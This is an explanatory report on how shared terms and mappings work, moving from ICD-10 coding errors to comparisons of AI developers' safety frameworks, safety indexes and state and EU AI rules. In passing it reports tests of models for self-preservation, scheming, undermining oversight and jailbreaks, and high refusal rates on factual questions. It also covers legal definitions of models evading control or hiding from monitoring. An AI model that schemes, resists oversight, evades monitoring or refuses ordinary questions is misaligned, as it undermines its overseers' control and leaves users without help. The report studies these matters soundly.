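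Heslin, Owens and colleagues (2017), in *Trends in Opioid-related Inpatient Stays Shifted*, compared hospital records from 14 states before and after the switch to ICD-10-CM. The number of stays with an opioid-related diagnosis jumped by 14.1%, according to ACDIS's *Number of reported opioid-related diagnoses increased after ICD-10-CM implementation*. Some of the increase may have been real, since the country was in an opioid epidemic. But the jump came just as the codes changed, which suggests that much of it was due to the new codes.

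Recorded rates of other diagnoses moved in both directions. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* describes a study of Medicare patients in which recorded heart rhythm disorders fell by 8.9% and psychoses rose by 10.9%. *Impact of ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM coding transition on trauma hospitalization trends* found that recorded rates of traumatic brain injury and firearm injury among young adults also rose at the switch. Researchers could find these breaks because they knew the date of the change and had years of records from before and after it. AI developers' policies are much newer, and each developer revises its own at a different time.

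Official tables link the old codes to the new ones, but many of the links are tangled. The narrative review cites Boyd and colleagues, who studied 24,008 billing diagnoses from Illinois and classed 36% of the mappings from ICD-9 to ICD-10 as "convoluted". Suppose a recipe website replaces two headings, "Soups" and "Stews", with three. It splits the soups between "Broths" and "Chowders", and the stews between "Chowders" and "Casseroles". The number of chowders can't be compared with the old number of soups or of stews, so only the total for all the headings is still comparable.

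The problem also varied by medical specialty. Becker's ASC Review reported convoluted mappings for 5% of codes in haematology and 60% in obstetrics and injuries, so an average for the whole vocabulary would have been little use to someone studying childbirth.

A better table can't fully repair this kind of break, because the old records often lack the detail the new codes require. In the interview *Trends in Opioid-Related Inpatient Stays Shifted After Switch to ICD-10 Coding*, Heslin's team advises researchers to compare the number of cases before and after the switch, analyse groups of patients separately, and be careful with any trend that spans the switch.

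### Errors that reached patients

The best-documented case involving patients' care is QRISK2, a calculator that estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. The company TPP had built it into SystmOne, its record system for family doctors. QRISK2 and SystmOne used different versions of the Read codes, so TPP had to map between them. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports that some codes were missing from the tool and that TPP also made errors in the mapping.

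The errors mattered only when SystmOne filled in the calculator from a patient's record, or when a practice used the scores to search for patients. Geddes explains in *Advice from NHS to practices affected by QRISK2 IT error* that doctors who cleared the form and typed in the details themselves got the right score. So did those who used QRISK2 online. Scores given since 2009 may have been wrong, but TPP didn't identify the problem until April 2016.

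Doctors use the score to decide whom to treat, so even small errors could matter. British guidelines recommended offering statins, which lower cholesterol, to people with a risk above 10% if lifestyle changes were not enough. A patient with a true risk of 11% and a score of 9% might therefore not have been offered statins. TPP estimated that the errors affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients. It said that most of the differences were small, and that only a "handful" of patients had crossed a treatment threshold and would need to see their doctor again. TPP had an interest in playing down the problem, but in June 2016 the British medicines regulator also judged the overall risk to be low (MHRA, 2016).

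TPP disabled the calculator, made new mappings with official help, and recalculated the scores. Doctors then had to review the affected patients, starting with those most likely to need treatment they weren't getting. The damage was hard to undo for patients already on statins who now scored below 10%, because the low score might mean that they had never needed the drug or that the drug was working. Geddes includes advice that doctors should explain this uncertainty and let the patient choose whether to continue.

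A second case comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which began introducing a new record system in October 2020. The new system sent each drug's identification number to a shared database, and hospitals still on the old system used these numbers to check new prescriptions for allergies and dangerous combinations. *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024), a report by the VA's inspector general, found that a software error had attached wrong numbers to prescriptions filled by mail. Patients received the right drugs, but the safety checks on their next prescriptions could fail.

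Nobody noticed until March 2023, when staff at a hospital with the old system saw an incorrect check. The developers had tested whether data reached the shared database, but not whether it was still accurate when the old system read it. A software patch corrected new prescriptions within a week. Officials decided to let the old prescriptions expire rather than correct the wrong numbers already in the database, which affected about 120,000 patients. In February 2025, VA OIG closed its recommendation to correct the data.

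One veteran was harmed during this period, but probably not by a wrong code. In *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case*, Case (2024) told Congress about a patient who needed prednisone, a steroid, and ended up in an emergency room without it. The pharmacist who checked the patient's medicines couldn't see the latest prescription because it was missing from the old system. That was a failure to transfer data, and nothing in the testimony suggests that anyone had mapped prednisone to the wrong drug.

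Neither case provides good evidence that a mapping error physically injured anyone. In the American case, this is partly because nobody had checked. About 67,000 of the patients with wrong numbers had received prescriptions at hospitals with the old system. When the inspector general reported in March 2024, the VA still didn't know whether any of them had been harmed.

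## Does a shared vocabulary make developers comparable?

Outsiders can read AI developers' safety frameworks but can rarely inspect the developers' filters, so many comparisons rely on documents. Shared criteria make it easier to compare what developers promise, but they don't show whose safeguards work better. That requires testing the safeguards in the same way, and even then the result can depend on what the testers count as a failure.

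### Scoring twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of the same twelve companies that METR had compared. METR recorded only whether each element was present, while Stelling and colleagues judged how fully each company addressed each of 65 criteria.

The criteria adapt risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them (including deciding how much risk is acceptable), treating them with safeguards, and governance. Each score is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A zero means the company doesn't mention the subject in its framework, and 100% means it meets the highest standard. A commitment worded as "we will" earns a higher score than one worded as "we may consider".

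| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
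| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

The scores are low partly because the team chose an aspirational standard, drawn from industries with decades of practice. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap is widest in governance, where combining the best provisions would give a score of 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies could borrow governance practices from banks and nuclear operators, while good ways to analyse AI risk may not exist yet.

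One researcher first scored three of the groups, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. The paper doesn't report how often the researchers agreed before discussing their differences. The boundary between a "partially addressed" criterion (25%) and a "moderately addressed" one (50%) leaves much room for judgment, so Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI means little. Anthropic has since replaced the May 2025 policy that the team scored.

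### Missing words or missing practice?

A low score could mean that a developer lacks a practice, or only that its text lacks the words for it. Stelling and colleagues published the quotations and reasoning behind their scores, so readers can check the scores themselves.

Using a different name for something seems to have little effect on a company's score. One criterion requires a risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft don't set one out under that name, but each received 25% because the scorers inferred a tolerance from the company's capability thresholds. All three lost most of the points because they hadn't said how much harm, or how high a probability of it, they would accept.

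Using the expected words doesn't raise a developer's score much either. Microsoft writes of "mapping, measuring, and mitigating risks", but it scored 0% on the criterion for publishing risk models because it doesn't trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm. On the criterion for an executive risk officer, Anthropic scored 75% because its policy lists the duties of its "Responsible Scaling Officer", while Microsoft scored 25% because it doesn't clearly define the job of its "Chief Responsible AI Officer".

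Companies get no credit for practices they describe only outside their frameworks. The team scored only the frameworks, partly so that companies that publish a great deal wouldn't have an advantage. In 2022 Anthropic published research on open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for risks that nobody has listed in advance. Anthropic still scored 0% for this practice because its framework doesn't commit to it, and the research might have been an experiment that the company later dropped. OpenAI also scored 0%, although Stelling and colleagues cite its GPT-4o documentation as a possible foundation for this kind of testing.

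Suppose the scorers had accepted that documentation and given OpenAI 50% for looking for unknown risks internally. This criterion makes up 70% of a subgroup, which is 20% of the group on identifying risks, which is a quarter of the total. OpenAI would therefore gain:

0.50 × 0.70 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.0175, or about 1.8 percentage points

Its total would rise from 33% to about 35%, which would put it ahead of Anthropic's 34% unless Anthropic received similar credit for its 2022 research. So the order of the top two companies depends on which documents count.

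Most single judgments affect the total less. Microsoft received 10% on a criterion about how strong its safeguards against misuse must be, because its framework only refers to the requirements of a separate Responsible AI Program. If those requirements had earned it 50%, its total would have risen by about 0.3 points. A large change in one part can barely change a total with many parts, as with the Charlson score for hospital patients.

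Companies can also earn points for promises they don't keep. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. They scored the frameworks at face value, so a breach like this doesn't lower a score. xAI did lose points when it changed many of its commitments from "would" to "may" in August 2025, though outsiders can't tell whether its practices also changed.

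The scorers sometimes used terms inconsistently too. They credit Amazon with covering CBRN weapons, then list nuclear and radiological risks among those it leaves out, although CBRN includes both. They list harmful manipulation among the risks Google DeepMind covers but later say that persuasion is excluded, even though the criterion treats the two as one subject. The later remark may date from an earlier version of the framework, since Google DeepMind added manipulation in an update. It isn't clear whether either mistake affected a score.

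At least one company earned points for using a shared vocabulary because the terms came with measurable content. Google DeepMind scored 50% for having numerical security targets because it refers to RAND's security levels, which describe attackers in concrete terms, such as one skilled person who spends several weeks and up to $10,000 on an attack. Anthropic, with 10%, was the only other company to score above zero. But Google DeepMind says it follows RAND's security goals and principles, not the specific measures RAND lists. Two developers could therefore name the same RAND level and use different controls, so a shared level name is a less reliable basis for comparing them than it appears.

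A low score in this assessment therefore usually means a company hasn't made a clear commitment in its framework. Stelling and colleagues argue that this is worth measuring because investors, regulators and the public can hold a company only to what it has published. They acknowledge that a company with strong but undocumented practices might score below one that writes better policies. They didn't judge whether the promised measures would work, so a company could earn points for a capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

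### Grading documents and conduct together

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute is a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June, including company documents, test results, news reports and survey answers.

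Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence, and each graded the areas they knew about from A to F. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades to get the overall grade. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta received a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F.

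The indicator for external testing before release shows how the index handles different measures that companies may describe alike. One company might hire a contractor that gets most of its income from that company, while another gives access to an independent laboratory. Both could call this "external safety testing". The 2026 survey therefore asks companies to state any financial, governance or commercial ties to each tester, so the institute can count all external testing but judge the testers' independence separately. A crosswalk could do the same by adding a column for the testers' independence.

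Other differences disappear in the grades. The "current harms" area combines nine indicators, including safety tests, user privacy, watermarks on AI output and military use. The institute sets no fixed weights, so each expert decides which indicators matter most. The example below shows how this could hide differences between two imaginary companies, using two indicators, each graded from 0 to 4.

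| | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | 4 | 2 |
| Military use | 1 | 3 |
| First expert (70% tests, 30% military use) | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Second expert (30% tests, 70% military use) | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Average of the two experts | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The experts disagree about which company is better, but the companies' published averages are equal. Readers of the real index couldn't detect such a disagreement from the published grades, because the institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential.

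The index and the SaferAI assessment can be compared for the five companies that appear in both.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, overall | Index grade for safety frameworks | Index grade overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The two assessments rank developers in a similar order, but this is weak confirmation because they aren't independent. The institute's own experts graded the safety frameworks, but the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. Readers' impressions also depend heavily on the scale. Many would take Anthropic's 34% as a fail and its B− as a respectable pass, although both draw on much of the same evidence. Anthropic also changed its policy between the two assessments, which may explain part of the difference.

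Whether Meta or Google DeepMind ranks higher depends on which evidence is counted. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead because it makes more explicit commitments about modelling risks and monitoring models after release. They contrast this with AI Lab Watch, an earlier scorecard that also includes other evidence of safety work, such as published research. That scorecard gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

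### Objections to the index

Google DeepMind objected that the summer 2025 edition left out some of the company's safety work. The survey lets companies fill such gaps, and in 2026 five of the nine did so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. But the Future of Life Institute accepts that it often can't tell poor practice from poor disclosure. For example, it doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely publish enough about it. It also can't verify what companies report about themselves.

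One of the institute's experts objected that the grade for current harms is "not a fully representative assessment". Standard tests miss many harms, such as psychosis associated with chatbot use or damage to education. The institute agrees and says its approach probably understates the harm. It plans to broaden the area in later editions.

A focus on published frameworks could also be unfair to Chinese companies, because regulation may make them do what American companies promise voluntarily. To reduce this bias, the institute gives its experts an explanation of Chinese rules. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D− for safety frameworks despite having published none, while xAI has published one and received a D. The institute says the two Chinese companies' grades largely reflect the regulatory environment. It still wants both companies to publish frameworks, and calls leaving safety entirely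 to the government "complete passivity".

The choice of indicators can also be challenged. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. If all indicators in that area counted equally, these two would make up 2/10 × 1/6, or about 3%, of the overall grade. That is too little to explain the gap between an F and a C, but it could separate two companies with nearly equal scores.

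Comparisons between editions also need care, because the 2026 edition added indicators for serious incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel. These changes could partly explain OpenAI's fall from a C+ to a C.

### Running the same tests

With a common test, nobody has to decide whether two developers' terms match. Anthropic and OpenAI came close to a common test in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own tests on the other's publicly available models. They published the results that August.

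| Tester | Models tested | What it tested | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse, and ability to undermine oversight | o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as Anthropic's models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse |
| OpenAI | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Handling of conflicting instructions, resistance to jailbreaks, hallucination, and scheming (deceptively pursuing a hidden goal) | The Claude models handled conflicting instructions well but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini |

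The hallucination results show why a shared test still needs a shared definition of failure. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers. A model that often refuses can therefore rank above or below one that refuses less, depending on how the testers score refusals.

Suppose model A refuses 70 of 100 questions and gets 10 of the other 30 wrong, while model B refuses 10 and gets 30 of the other 90 wrong. A's error rate is 10% across all the questions and B's is 30%, but both get 33% of the questions they answer wrong. A report that gave only a "hallucination rate" could make A look three times as reliable as B or no better, depending on which rate it used.

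The companies cautioned that the comparisons weren't exactly like-for-like, because each knew its own models better and had different access to them. They also relaxed some safeguards outside the models to run the tests. The results therefore concern the models' own behaviour and don't show whose misuse classifiers or account checks work better. Both companies have since replaced these models, so the exercise is now more useful as an example of method than as a ranking.

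### A shared list of harms

Another way to compare developers is to sort their models' bad answers into common categories. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that runs AI benchmarks, created a taxonomy of hazards for this purpose. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, has twelve categories, including violent crimes, hate, privacy, indiscriminate weapons, and suicide and self-harm.

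MLCommons gives every model the same set of prompts and keeps about 12,000 of them hidden so that developers can't train on them. Software checks whether each answer breaks the rules for its category. MLCommons gives each model one of five grades, from poor to excellent, based mainly on how often the model fails compared with a reference system. In the first release, it graded models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, among others. MLCommons didn't need to match the companies' names for their safeguards, because it looked only at the answers.

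Meta based the categories in Llama Guard 3, a misuse classifier that other developers can run, on the MLCommons taxonomy and added one for abuse of tools that run code. A developer that uses Llama Guard can therefore relate what its filter blocks to what the MLCommons benchmark tests.

Safety frameworks still use their own lists. Most companies monitor two to four areas of risk, according to Stelling and colleagues, and the areas differ between companies. Anthropic's category for chemical and biological weapons is a broad match for the MLCommons category "indiscriminate weapons", which also covers nuclear and radiological weapons and powerful explosives. A framework's cyberattack category is at best a broad match for "non-violent crimes", which covers hacking along with offences such as fraud. Automated AI research has no match, because a single answer about it harms nobody.

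The results wouldn't be interchangeable even if the categories matched well. The benchmark measures how often a model gives an unacceptable answer, while a capability threshold concerns how much the model could help an attacker. A model that refuses every question about weapons could receive an excellent grade and still cross a weapons threshold, because evaluators also test what it can do when someone gets past the refusals.

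### What a single measure changes

Sociologists call the process behind these scores commensuration. In *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens describe it as turning different qualities into a common measure, as prices do for goods. This makes complicated things much easier to compare. But it also changes what people notice, because whatever the measure leaves out can start to seem irrelevant.

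The comparisons of AI developers simplify in this way. A reader who sees only Anthropic's C+ doesn't learn that the company received a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, which concerns its preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. News coverage can include more than the grade. Axios' report on the index, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), began with the weakened commitments and gave the rankings afterwards.

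There is much less evidence that scores change what developers do. G42 is the most suggestive case. SaferAI, whose researchers disclose the connection, helped G42 write its framework and later scored it. G42 came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, and earned 90% for its risk committee and its external audits. G42 may have learned to write what the scorers wanted to read, or good advice may equally have led it to set up a real committee and hire real auditors, and the scores can't show which happened.

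Elsewhere, developers have moved away from what the scorers reward. SaferAI first published ratings in October 2024. In 2025, Google DeepMind changed its threshold for AI research, replacing an example of progress at twice the historical rate with "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and lost points for being less precise. The 2026 index recommends that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make their thresholds measurable. It also reports that all four have weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own. If scores influence these companies, they have done so less than competition or the companies' own doubts about fixed rules.

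Readers can avoid some of the simplification when scorers publish the component scores as well as the total. Someone who cares only about external audits can take that criterion from the SaferAI tables and ignore the other 64, or change the weights and recalculate the ranking. The index allows less of this because it publishes its evidence and a grade for each area, but not the experts' individual grades and weights. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how a company's conduct led to its letter grade.

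## How do laws and standards change the words developers use?

Laws have clearly changed the words developers use, while published scores have had little visible effect. The rules that matter most to the largest developers are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. These rules define the harms developers must consider, but let them choose their own capability thresholds and most of their safeguards. In response, Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a compliance document in legal terms and kept a separate policy in its own terms.

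### What the rules fix and what they leave open

*California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) requires a company to publish a "frontier AI framework" if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and has annual revenues above $500 million. The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the security of model weights. The law defines twelve terms, including "deploy" and "model weight", but does not define "threshold" or "mitigation".

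New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state then amended the act to match California's law, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its text (New York State Senate, 2026) repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. The main duty differs slightly. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the ten subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. An office in New York's financial regulator can write further rules, which may settle how much detail is enough.

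The EU's code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Seven of the twelve companies in METR's comparison have signed at least the safety chapter: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out that chapter's commitments, which apply only to the most advanced models.

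| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | The same | Four specified "systemic risks" (CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation), plus others the developer identifies |
| Thresholds | The developer defines its own | The same | The developer defines its own "systemic risk tiers", which must meet three conditions |
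| Safeguards | "Mitigations", with no list, and security for unreleased weights | The same | A list of examples, plus detailed security measures |

A developer could set its weapons threshold very high and still satisfy SB 53, as long as it described the threshold and followed its own framework. The EU code is stricter. Its tiers must be "measurable" and refer to what a model can do, and at least one must be beyond what the model has reached. The developer must also explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable. But the code's glossary doesn't define "measurable", so it is unclear whether a verbal threshold like Microsoft's would qualify.

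The code's examples of safeguards include cleaning training data, filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse some requests, releasing it in stages, and giving outsiders tools to protect themselves. These five correspond roughly to the Frontier Model Forum's five types. Developers can choose which safeguards to use, as long as they are appropriate and hold up against attack.

The security rules are more specific. They call for multi-factor authentication, for example, and encryption of at least 256 bits where appropriate. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. This tests equivalence by function, as NIST's mapping method does.

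Even the code uses "red-teaming" in two senses, and its glossary doesn't define either. The term first means a way to evaluate a model and later a way to test the security of networks and buildings.

### What "catastrophic risk" means in law

In California and New York, an incident meets the definition only if the harm is large enough and the model does one of three things: gives "expert-level assistance" with a CBRN weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades the control of its developer or user.

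Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to find weaknesses in hospital software, directs the attack itself, and 60 patients die. The harm is large enough, but people supervised the attack, so it probably falls outside the definition. The EU code's "cyber offence" would cover it if the attack were large and sophisticated enough, because that category includes making it easier for people to carry out attacks. An analyst who matched the two laws' cyber provisions on the word "cyberattack" would miss this difference.

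The American definition also specifies what to compare a model's help with, which developers decide differently. It excludes information that is already public in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't use this exclusion merely because a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. This standard is closer to Google DeepMind's baseline of no generative AI than to OpenAI's, which is the tools available in 2021.

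An earlier draft of SB 53 set a different threshold for victims, requiring more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that the draft also called the framework by a different name, a "safety and security protocol".

California law has two definitions of "catastrophic risk". *Labor Code section 1107*, which concerns employees who report dangers, uses nearly the same wording as the rules on frameworks but replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model". A frontier developer's smaller model, trained with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, can therefore pose a catastrophic risk under the Labor Code but not under those rules. The wider definition makes sense for employees, who may see a danger in a model of any size. A crosswalk that includes California's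 term would need to specify which definition it uses.

### Anthropic's two vocabularies

In its 2026 scaling policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It explains in a footnote that it uses the term in its "plain meaning" and covers legal definitions in separate documents.

The plain and legal meanings of "catastrophic" overlap, but neither contains the other, so a crosswalk would record them as intersecting. An autonomous cyberattack that killed 60 people would be catastrophic under California's definition, but it would hardly threaten humanity or destabilise global systems. Automated research that gradually upset the balance of power between countries could be catastrophic in Anthropic's sense but not in California's, which requires a single incident.

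The lists of risks also differ. When Anthropic announced the Frontier Compliance Framework it wrote for SB 53, it listed cyber offence, all four kinds of CBRN threat, sabotage by AI and loss of control. The scaling policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear threats. But it has a separate threshold for automated research, which Anthropic's summary of the framework doesn't mention.

In a June 2026 proposal for regulation, Anthropic used "catastrophic risk" in a third sense. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the proposal listed biological weapons, large-scale discovery of software vulnerabilities, loss of control, and AI that automates its own research. Because the meaning differs between documents, anyone quoting Anthropic on catastrophic risk has to name the document.

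There are good reasons to keep the scaling policy's vocabulary separate from the law's. Anthropic wants the policy to focus on the risks it considers most important, and if the policy used legal definitions, Anthropic would have to rewrite it whenever a legislature changed one. The footnote may also offer some legal protection. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and without the footnote, a reader might take a sentence in the policy as a claim about the legal term.

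### OpenAI's two vocabularies

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) calls the *Preparedness Framework* the "foundation" of its approach and describes the new document as applying the relevant parts of it to particular legal duties. Because the new document has to address duties in both California and the EU, OpenAI uses "systemic" to cover both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks.

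Combining the two sets of rules changed several of their terms.

| Term in the rules | OpenAI's version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| California: death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people | "Greater than 50 fatalities" | No mention of serious injury |
| California: murder, assault, extortion or theft by an unsupervised model | Part of "loss of control" | Merged with evading control, a separate item in the law |
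| EU: distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers | Distorting human behaviour, for example through influence operations | No mention of beliefs or decision-makers, but new examples such as election interference |
| EU: "risk modelling" | "Systemic risk modelling" and "threat modeling" | OpenAI uses both terms |

The first change could matter in an accident that killed 30 people and seriously injured 40. The legal count would be 70, which is over the limit, but OpenAI's would include only the 30 deaths. OpenAI probably hasn't narrowed its duty, because it gives the figure as one example of severe harm and says elsewhere that its definition covers catastrophic risks under the Californian law. But someone who read only the sentence with the figure would get the wrong threshold.

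The last row shows that an old term can remain in use after a developer adopts a new one. Samwald and colleagues chose "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. OpenAI adopted "risk modelling" but still used "threat modelling" a few lines later.

OpenAI also describes the EU's "Model Report" as what California calls a "Transparency Report", but the two names are not an exact match. California's report is public and includes basic facts such as the model's release date and languages. The EU's goes to a regulator, the AI Office, and must include a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable and at least five random samples from each relevant test. OpenAI could still satisfy both rules with one long document.

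OpenAI's own two frameworks also match only in part. Their weapons levels match closely, but their levels for AI self-improvement don't. In the *Preparedness Framework*, a model can reach "Critical" for self-improvement by making research five times faster for several months. The compliance document puts self-improvement under "loss of control", where Tier 3 describes a model that outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods and can hide from monitoring. Tier 3 adds stealth and omits the condition about speed, so a model that made research five times faster but couldn't evade monitoring could be "Critical" without reaching Tier 3.

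OpenAI's public document contains no tiers for manipulation, although the code requires measurable tiers for each of its four specified risks. OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release is often a better remedy than testing beforehand. The public document is only a summary of what OpenAI gives the EU, so the full version may contain tiers.

### One event, different legal names

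Legal terms can't simply be merged, because similar terms can cover different events. California and New York require developers to report a "critical safety incident", while the EU code uses "serious incident". If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the EU code requires the developer to report the theft within five days. Under the two American laws, stolen weights count only if the theft leads to death or injury, so the developer may have nothing to report.

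If somebody is injured, the theft counts in all three places, but the deadlines differ. California allows 15 days from discovery and New York allows 72 hours. Both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

OpenAI uses its own definition of a safety incident in its daily work, which is broader than the legal ones. Staff investigate the event first, then check which laws require a report. This order preserves the details that each legal test needs. If staff recorded only whether an event was a "critical safety incident", they could miss a report that EU law requires.

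### ISO's vocabulary for risk

Other industries already share a vocabulary for managing risk, much of it from ISO, the international standards body. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a research memo from Oxford, compares this vocabulary with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta.

| ISO term | Meaning | Nearest counterpart in the frameworks | Main difference |
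|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding and describing risks | A list of risks chosen in advance | Developers rarely describe how they would find new ones |
| Risk criteria | The basis for judging how significant a risk is | Capability thresholds | Often no stated link to severity or likelihood |
| Risk analysis | Working out the nature and level of a risk | Mostly model evaluations | A test score isn't a level of risk |
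| Risk evaluation | Comparing the analysis with the criteria | Checking whether a model has crossed a threshold | Easily confused with "model evaluation" |
| Risk treatment | Changing the risk | Mitigations or safeguards | Treatment can also mean accepting a risk or passing it to someone else |

A program that matched similar labels would probably link "risk evaluation" to "model evaluation", which belongs under risk analysis. A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), prefers "mitigation" to "treatment" because "treatment" also covers measures such as insurance, which can shift the cost of an accident without making it less likely.

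The most important gap concerns risk criteria. In aviation, the criterion is a number: failures that prevent a plane from flying and landing safely must occur less than once per billion flight hours. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so this is one failure in:

1,000,000,000 / 8,760 ≈ 114,155 years of continuous flight

A capability threshold has no such figure. It describes what a model can do, but the risk also depends on who uses the model and what safeguards it has. Suppose two equally capable models have crossed a weapons threshold, and one user in a million makes a dangerous request each year. The first model has 10 million users and a filter that stops 99% of these requests. The second has 100 users and no filter.

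| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests per year | 10 | 0.0001 |
| Share that the filter misses | 1% | 100% |
| Dangerous requests answered per year | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

The first model answers 1,000 times as many dangerous requests, although both models are on the same side of the threshold. According to the memo, levels within one framework may not be comparable either. "High" for cyberattacks and "High" for biological weapons could stand for very different combinations of severity and likelihood.

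Developers can reply that nobody has the data to reliably quantify the chance of an AI-assisted attack. With a capability threshold, they at least know when to act. The EU code adopts part of each approach. Its tiers refer to capabilities, but developers must separately estimate the probability and severity of each harm. They can give the estimate as a word, and one of the code's examples is "critical", which developers already use in several ways.

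Ziosi and colleagues see weaknesses as well as strengths in the ISO vocabulary. The standards are abstract and predate the widespread use of general-purpose models. Their definitions also conflict. ISO's general standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can include good outcomes, while its standard for medical devices defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm.

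The memo is a careful reading of five documents from 2025, but it does not measure whether other readers would match the terms the same way. Its lead author was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the EU code, so the memo's agreement with the code about what frameworks lack is not independent confirmation.

### What became of the official glossaries

Governments have also tried to agree on terms without putting them into law. The EU and the United States published a joint list of AI terms in 2023 through their Trade and Technology Council and expanded it in 2024. NIST published a glossary of trustworthy AI in 2023, as well as crosswalks between its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and other standards.

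The later rules show little sign of the joint list. SB 53 defines its own terms, and the EU code's glossary uses the AI Act's definitions where they exist and its own for everything else. Europe and California use different names for the main harm, the main report and the incidents that developers must disclose. The list didn't produce a common legal vocabulary, though the people who drafted the rules may have consulted it.

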